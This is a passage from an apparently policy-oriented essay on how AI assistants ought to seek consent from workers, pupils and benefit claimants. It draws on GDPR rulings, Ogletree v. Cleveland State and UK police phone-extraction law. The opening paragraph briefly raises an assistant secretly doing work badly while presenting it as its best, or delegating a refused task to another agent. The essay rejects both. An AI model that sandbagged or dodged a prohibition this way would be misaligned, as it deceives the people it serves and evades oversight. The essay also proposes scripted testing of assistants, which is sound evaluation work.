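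If the assistant refuses, it should do so openly. Askell and Carlsmith call this being a "transparent conscientious objector", who need not give every reason but must make clear that it is not helping. The assistant shouldn't do the work badly on purpose and present it as its best, or pass the job to another AI agent that hasn't seen the threat. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec has a similar rule against getting round a prohibition by delegating.

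A deployer can avoid most of these disputes by stating in the assistant's instructions what it should do after each answer. An assistant that holds off is then following those instructions.

### What the deployer and the developer have to do

Good wording can't make up for a manager who punishes refusals. The deployer has to decide whether to ask at all, make the promises in the message true, stop managers from raising the subject, and provide the alternative. It should also keep the assistant that asks separate from any system with power over the person. In some of the workplaces Lee and colleagues studied, software scheduled the work and people followed its output as instructions. If the same assistant assigns the Christmas shifts and asks an agent for the use of her voice, she has reason to be careful how she answers.

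Lee and colleagues also describe bankers who had to explain software's loan decisions to customers. The bankers were still responsible for decisions they no longer had the authority to make. A company that lets its assistant decide which yeses to trust could put a team leader in the same position, having to explain an imitation she never approved. The company should name someone senior, outside the agents' line of management, to decide doubtful cases and answer for them.

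The developer controls what the company can't easily build for itself. It can make consent requests distinct from routine prompts, hide individual answers from administrators by default, and make sure an imitation can be deleted before anyone sells it. It can also stop a deployer from removing the No button. A deployer could often get around this by building its own screen, so the developer's usage policy should forbid that too.

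Someone also has to test whether the assistant follows the rule, since both developers accept that their models may fall short of their published aims. Before launch, the company could run several hundred scripted conversations in which a simulated employee accepts, refuses, hesitates, says nothing or withdraws, and count how often the assistant follows the rule. In some scripts, a simulated manager should ask who refused. In others, the company should instruct the assistant to promise that refusing has no consequences. Developers could run the same test on each new model and publish the results, so that deployers could compare assistants before choosing one.

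## Applying the procedure in schools and public agencies

A call-centre employee who can't accept her employer's terms can resign, but a pupil usually has to attend school, and a benefits claimant has no other office to apply to. Two invented requests, both set in an EU country, show how this lack of alternatives changes the procedure.

In the first case, a 14-year-old at a public school is recovering from an operation and will sit her history exam at home, in the bedroom she shares with her younger sister. The school's exam assistant asks her to turn on her laptop camera, show the whole room and leave the camera running while software looks for signs of cheating.

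In the second case, a man who has lost most of his warehouse shifts applies for help with his rent. The benefits office's AI assistant shows a request to read his bank transactions from the past year, with two buttons labeled "Connect my bank" and "Not now".

| | Call-centre employee | Pupil | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person leave? | Yes, but she loses her wages | Rarely, because she has to attend school | He can drop the claim, but then he can't pay his rent |
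| Can the institution get what it needs another way? | Not if it wants to imitate her in particular | Yes, a teacher can watch her sit the exam | Yes, from payslips and bank statements |
| Can it insist? | In the United States, often, by making it a term of the job | On a supervised exam, but hardly on seeing her bedroom | On proof of income, but not necessarily on this proof |

### Facial recognition in a Swedish classroom

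In late 2018 Anderstorp High School in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, spent three weeks testing ways to register 22 students automatically. The school and its supplier, Tieto, tried tags, smartphone apps and facial recognition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden* reports that teachers there spent 17,280 hours a year on registration, roughly the hours of ten full-time employees.

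According to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, the school kept the facial recognition data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet. Guardians gave explicit consent, and students could stay out of the trial.

The regulator still fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), the country's first fine under the GDPR. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection explains in *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) that the consent was invalid because of the "clear imbalance" between the students and the school's operator. The school had also failed to assess the risks properly or consult the regulator first, and had collected more personal data than it needed to take attendance.

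The ruling on consent seems harsh to a parent who was happy to agree and could have refused, because nobody had to show that any family felt pressured. But even wholehearted consent would not have made the facial recognition necessary. The school was testing tags and apps in the same project, which might have saved much of the same time without scanning anyone's face.

### Facial recognition at French school gates

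In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two high schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille. The system would identify students at the gates and track visitors' movements. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, opposed the plan. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quotes the CNIL's view that a system used mostly on minors, just to make entry smoother and safer, was neither necessary nor proportionate.

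The trial never ran, but the region had not withdrawn its decision to hold it, and in February 2020 the Marseille administrative court annulled that decision in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020). The region had no power to launch the trial, because supervising pupils is the head teacher's job, and the schools' agreement could not give the region that power. The region had planned to have students, or the parents of minors, sign a consent form. The court held that a signature alone did not sufficiently guarantee free and informed consent from people under the school's authority. The region had also failed to show that badges, with video cameras if necessary, would be inadequate.

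The Swedish regulator relied on the imbalance of power itself, whereas the court did not decide whether better safeguards could have made the consent free. Even if they could have, that would be of little use to a school that could use badges instead.

### When parents consent for a child

In France a parent or guardian has to consent for a child under 15, as the law firm Lexing (2019) explains. This helps with capacity, because a 14-year-old may not understand how long a company could keep a video of her bedroom or what a false accusation of cheating could do to her, but her mother probably does.

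Parental consent does much less to address pressure. The mother cares about her daughter's exam grade and may worry that the school will think the family difficult. Under Dougherty's Complaint Principle, a penalty that falls on someone other than the person consenting can still invalidate consent. The mother may also pressure her daughter, as happened to the boy in Millum's epilepsy example.

A parent also has less freedom with a child's rights than with her own. She can let a software company copy her own voice on a whim, but she has to decide about her daughter's voice for her daughter's sake. Once a child is old enough to have a view, a school should therefore ask both parent and child, as researchers often do, and accept a refusal from either. It should ask again as the child grows up, because a parent's consent for a seven-year-old is weak evidence of what the child will want at 14.

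### An opt-out that marks the child out

If two students in a class of 22 opt out of facial recognition, the teacher has to call their names every morning, and their classmates may tease them or assume they have something to hide. A child might agree to avoid this, although the school has threatened nobody.

As in the call centre, the school could hide who refused by leaving some willing students out of the system too. It would have to leave out the same ones for the whole trial, because if it picked new ones each day, the class would soon notice which two students were always left out.

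A refusal can also single out a student to the person who grades her. This could have happened at Cleveland State University in Ohio, where a proctor said that she would tell the professor about any student who refused a room scan.

### Room scans at Cleveland State

*Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, concerned a camera scan of a student's bedroom. The university offered two programs that use AI to flag suspicious behaviour in remote tests, and both included an instruction to scan the room with a camera first. No written university policy required the scans, and professors decided which programs to use.

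Ogletree, a chemistry student, objected to a line in the syllabus that let proctors ask to see students' surroundings, and the professor removed it. Two hours before a test in February 2021, the testing office emailed to say that a proctor would check the room. Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around and there was no time to secure them. The proctor asked for a scan of the room anyway, and Ogletree complied. The scan took less than a minute. Other students taking a remote test could see such scans, and an outside company kept the recording.

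The university argued that it had not coerced Ogletree, who was free to refuse. The proctor testified that she would have let a student who refused take the test. But she knew of no policy on refusals, and the court found that the consequences of refusing were uncertain. Higher Ed Dive reports that Ogletree claimed to have agreed in order to avoid a zero. If refusing would not have led to a zero, the university could have said so in one sentence in its email.

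The proctor had never known a student to refuse a scan, and the university cited students' acquiescence as evidence that scans were acceptable. The court replied that a practice can violate a reasonable expectation of privacy even if nearly everyone puts up with it. Ogletree, the one student known to have objected, also complied when asked, so universal compliance did not show which students were willing.

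The court held that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. It barred the university from scanning Ogletree's room again unless it offered a reasonable alternative or got express consent. The wording seems to require only one of these, but a school should do both, because consent means little if a student who refuses gets a zero.

An appeals court vacated the ruling on 4 December 2023 and ordered the lower court to dismiss the complaint, according to *Room Scans FAQs* by Honorlock, which makes one of the two programs. Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, explains that the appeals court acted on procedural grounds and that the lower court never analysed whether Ogletree had consented. Benne thinks future courts should consider the unequal power of teachers and students, and require that the student knew of the right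 to refuse. The second requirement would help less than it seems to, since most people in the phone experiments complied even after hearing that they could refuse.

A 14-year-old might do worse in an American court than Ogletree did. The court in that case noted that minors in compulsory education have a weaker privacy interest at school because the school has custody of them. American courts therefore treat compulsory attendance as a reason to protect a pupil's privacy less, even though it also makes her consent less meaningful.

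### Monitoring that pupils or schools can't refuse

Some schools monitor pupils without asking. Current and former students are suing the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, over its use of AI surveillance tools. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open records law. Although the order doesn't decide whether the surveillance was lawful, it shows how much work it can take to find out what a school's software does. A family that doesn't know what the software does can neither consent properly nor object.

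Schools can also lack a choice. Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) describes a Google policy that denied schools access to Google Search unless they also enabled AI features such as Gemini. Parents from eight states sued on 1 December. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that filed the suit, says the parents want a court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products. Under such a policy, if parents refuse Gemini, the only alternative a school can offer is a classroom without Google Search. A school should settle this with its supplier before asking any family to agree.

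### The exam request, step by step

1. **Showing the room needs personal consent.** The school decides how to supervise its exams, but the bedroom is part of the family's home. The camera could also film the younger sister, so the mother has to agree on behalf of both children.
2. **The girl's consent, or her mother's, is unlikely to be a lawful basis.** The Swedish regulator rejected consent for a three-week trial in a classroom, and a camera in a bedroom is more intrusive. The school could instead rely on its official task of running exams, but it would have to show that it needs the scan, which is hard if a teacher could sit with her. The software also may not judge from her face whether she is nervous, because the AI Act bans inferring emotions this way in schools.
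3. **The pressure is serious, though nobody has threatened her.** She may expect a zero, or think that refusing will look like an admission of cheating. The school may give a zero to a pupil who refuses all supervision, much as Dougherty's coach may drop a player who refuses a steroid test. It would wrong her by giving her a zero for refusing the camera when a teacher could have supervised her.
4. **A yes would reveal almost nothing.** Ogletree was an adult who had already objected in writing, and still complied. A 14-year-old who wants to start her exam is even less likely to refuse.
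5. **The school can make refusal safe at a modest cost.** She could sit the exam in a ground-floor room at school, or at the kitchen table with a teacher. The school should arrange this well before the exam, and the person who marks her paper should not know which option she chose.
6. **If no form of supervision works, the school should change the assessment.** The court in Ohio suggested a project or paper as an alternative to a remote test.

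The assistant should not ask for the room scan. Two weeks before the exam, it should ask the mother and daughter which of the other arrangements they prefer. If they don't reply, it should pass the matter to a teacher, because the girl still needs somewhere to sit her exam.

The school might still want to offer a camera because some families would rather not have a teacher in the house. It should get legal advice first, since the option to stay out did not make the Swedish trial lawful. The camera should show only the girl and her desk, and the assistant should use it only if both mother and daughter choose it. If the girl's sister walks in, the assistant should pause the recording. If the girl turns the camera off partway through, the assistant should let her finish and tell a teacher only that part of the exam was unsupervised. The teacher can then ask her a few questions about her answers.

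### Why the GDPR singles out public authorities

Recital 43's warning about unequal power specifically mentions public authorities. The benefits office, for example, has power over the claimant because it both asks for his data and decides whether he gets the money he needs for rent.

A public authority also shouldn't normally need consent, because the law defines its tasks and what it may do to carry them out. The GDPR doesn't let authorities rely on legitimate interests for those tasks, because legislators are supposed to provide the legal basis. If a benefits office could collect anything claimants agreed to share, it could get around the limits legislators had set, and claimants who need the money would rarely refuse.

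The presumption has exceptions. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a public school can ask students for permission to print their photographs in a magazine, as long as those who refuse lose nothing.

### Police requests for victims' phones

People who report a crime such as rape often have messages on their phones that could matter to the case. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, advised forces not to seize complainants' phones and to rely on consent instead. But its model notice warned that if a complainant refused, "it may not be possible for the investigation or prosecution to continue".

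The Information Commissioner's Office's *Mobile phone data extraction by police forces in England and Wales* (2020) found that relying solely on this consent was often unsuitable, for several reasons:

- Complainants may fear that refusing will end the case. The report cites an inspection in which missing consent for such material had contributed to dropping eight of 45 cases, although the complainants were otherwise cooperating fully.
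- Owners can't remember everything on their phones, so they don't know what they are agreeing to share.
- Phones contain other people's data, and the owner can't consent for them.
- Someone who has just been through a violent or sexual offence may be too traumatised to make a free and informed decision.
- The police may have to keep the material even if she withdraws her consent.

The regulator thought the police should usually rely on strict necessity, a legal ground that requires them to consider less intrusive ways of getting the evidence. The police should still explain what they want and seek the complainant's cooperation wherever possible.

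The notice may have been accurate, since a court can't convict a defendant who can't get a fair trial. If so, it was a warning rather than a threat. But it could still frighten someone into handing over her whole phone when the police needed only a dozen messages.

Parliament kept the complainant's agreement and added other conditions. Under section 39 of the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022*, in force since November 2022, an officer using the Act's power to examine a phone in a criminal investigation may treat its owner as having agreed only if:

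- the officer has not put undue pressure on her
- a written notice says what information the police want, why they want it and how they will handle it
- the notice also says that she may refuse, and that the investigation will not end merely because she does
- she has confirmed her agreement in writing and received a copy. If she can't write because of a disability or poor literacy, an officer may record her spoken confirmation.

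Her agreement isn't enough by itself. The UK government's *Electronic Devices Code of Practice* also requires the officer to believe that the phone holds relevant information and that extracting it is necessary and proportionate. The police should consider the suspect's phone first, and take screenshots if they need only a few messages. Someone at least one rank above the officer must approve the extraction.

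This is a good model for other authorities, because the police have to justify the request even to someone who would agree to anything, and the complainant can still say no. Its weakest point is the word "merely", because a case can still collapse if the missing messages were essential. An honest officer should tell the complainant if this is likely.

### Claimants and migrants

Immigration officers also received powers to extract data from phones. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, questions in its *Consultation response* how far consent can be informed when the person asking has so much power. An asylum seeker may have even more reason to comply than a crime victim, because the officer works for the department that decides whether asylum seekers can stay in the country.

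It is hard to find well-documented recent cases of an agency asking claimants or migrants to agree to AI analysis. This may be partly because agencies with legal powers don't need to ask. Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, for example, lets the government require banks, without the claimants' consent, to identify accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules.

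American law has long allowed agencies to make benefits depend on permission. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), which Cleveland State cited in its defence, a welfare recipient had refused a caseworker's home visit. The Supreme Court held that the visit was not a search in the constitutional sense. It reasoned that nobody would force her to allow the visit, that refusing was not a crime, and that if she refused, the aid would simply stop. This resembles the view that an employee accepts the terms of a job by staying, but it is less convincing here because a parent on welfare may have no other income.

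### The bank request, step by step

1. **Connecting the account needs the claimant's permission, but requiring proof of income does not.** The account is his. However, the law normally requires applicants to show that they qualify, and the office can refuse a claim without evidence. The assistant's question combines the two.
2. **The office should rely on its official task, not on consent.** It may then collect only what it needs. If he makes 75 transactions a month, a year's history contains 900. To check three months' wages and his savings, the office might need three of them and a balance. The rest could reveal his medicines, his union membership and the names of friends who lent him money. As with the phones, he won't remember everything in the account and can't consent for his friends.
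3. **He is under heavy pressure, and only some of it is legitimate.** The office does not wrong him by rejecting a claim with no proof of income. It would wrong him by rejecting the claim, or suspecting him of fraud, because he sent statements instead of connecting his account. The "Not now" button doesn't tell him which of these to expect. If he connects the account because he fears an illegitimate penalty, his consent is invalid.
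4. **A yes reveals little while connecting is much the fastest way to get paid.** The office could test this by making the alternatives equally fast. If 95% of claimants connect their accounts when statements take five weeks to process, and 60% do when both methods take two days, many were probably agreeing in order to avoid the delay.
5. **The office can make refusal safe by accepting payslips and statements on equal terms.** A person may need an extra day or two to read them, but any payment should cover the same period. Claimants without a scanner should be able to bring the papers to an office. If the agency uses AI to look for fraud, the system should not treat a refusal to connect as a sign of risk.
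6. **Legislators should decide what claimants have to prove, and each claimant should choose how to prove it.** If the office thinks it needs a full year of transactions from everyone, it should ask for a law that says so and defend that law in public.

The assistant should therefore drop the request for a year's transactions and replace it with a requirement and a choice:

> You need to show your income for the past three months and your current savings. You can upload payslips and statements, bring them to the office, or connect your bank account. If you connect it, we will see only your wages and your balance. Your choice will not affect the decision or how much you are paid. Please send your proof by 30 June. If we don't have it by then, we may have to close your claim.

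The office may say this only if it is true. If the software can't separate wages from other payments, the office should not offer the option to connect until the software can.

If someone chooses to connect their account, the assistant should read it once, keep what the decision requires and disconnect. If they decline, it should show them how to send the papers and not offer the connection again.

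The assistant should treat silence as a refusal to connect his bank account, but not as a decision to drop his claim. It should remind him before the deadline and pass the case to a member of staff who can phone him, since he may be ill or have lost his internet access. If he connects the account and then changes his mind, the assistant should stop reading it at once. The law may require the office to keep records it has already used to make a decision, so the assistant should tell him which ones it will keep and delete the rest.
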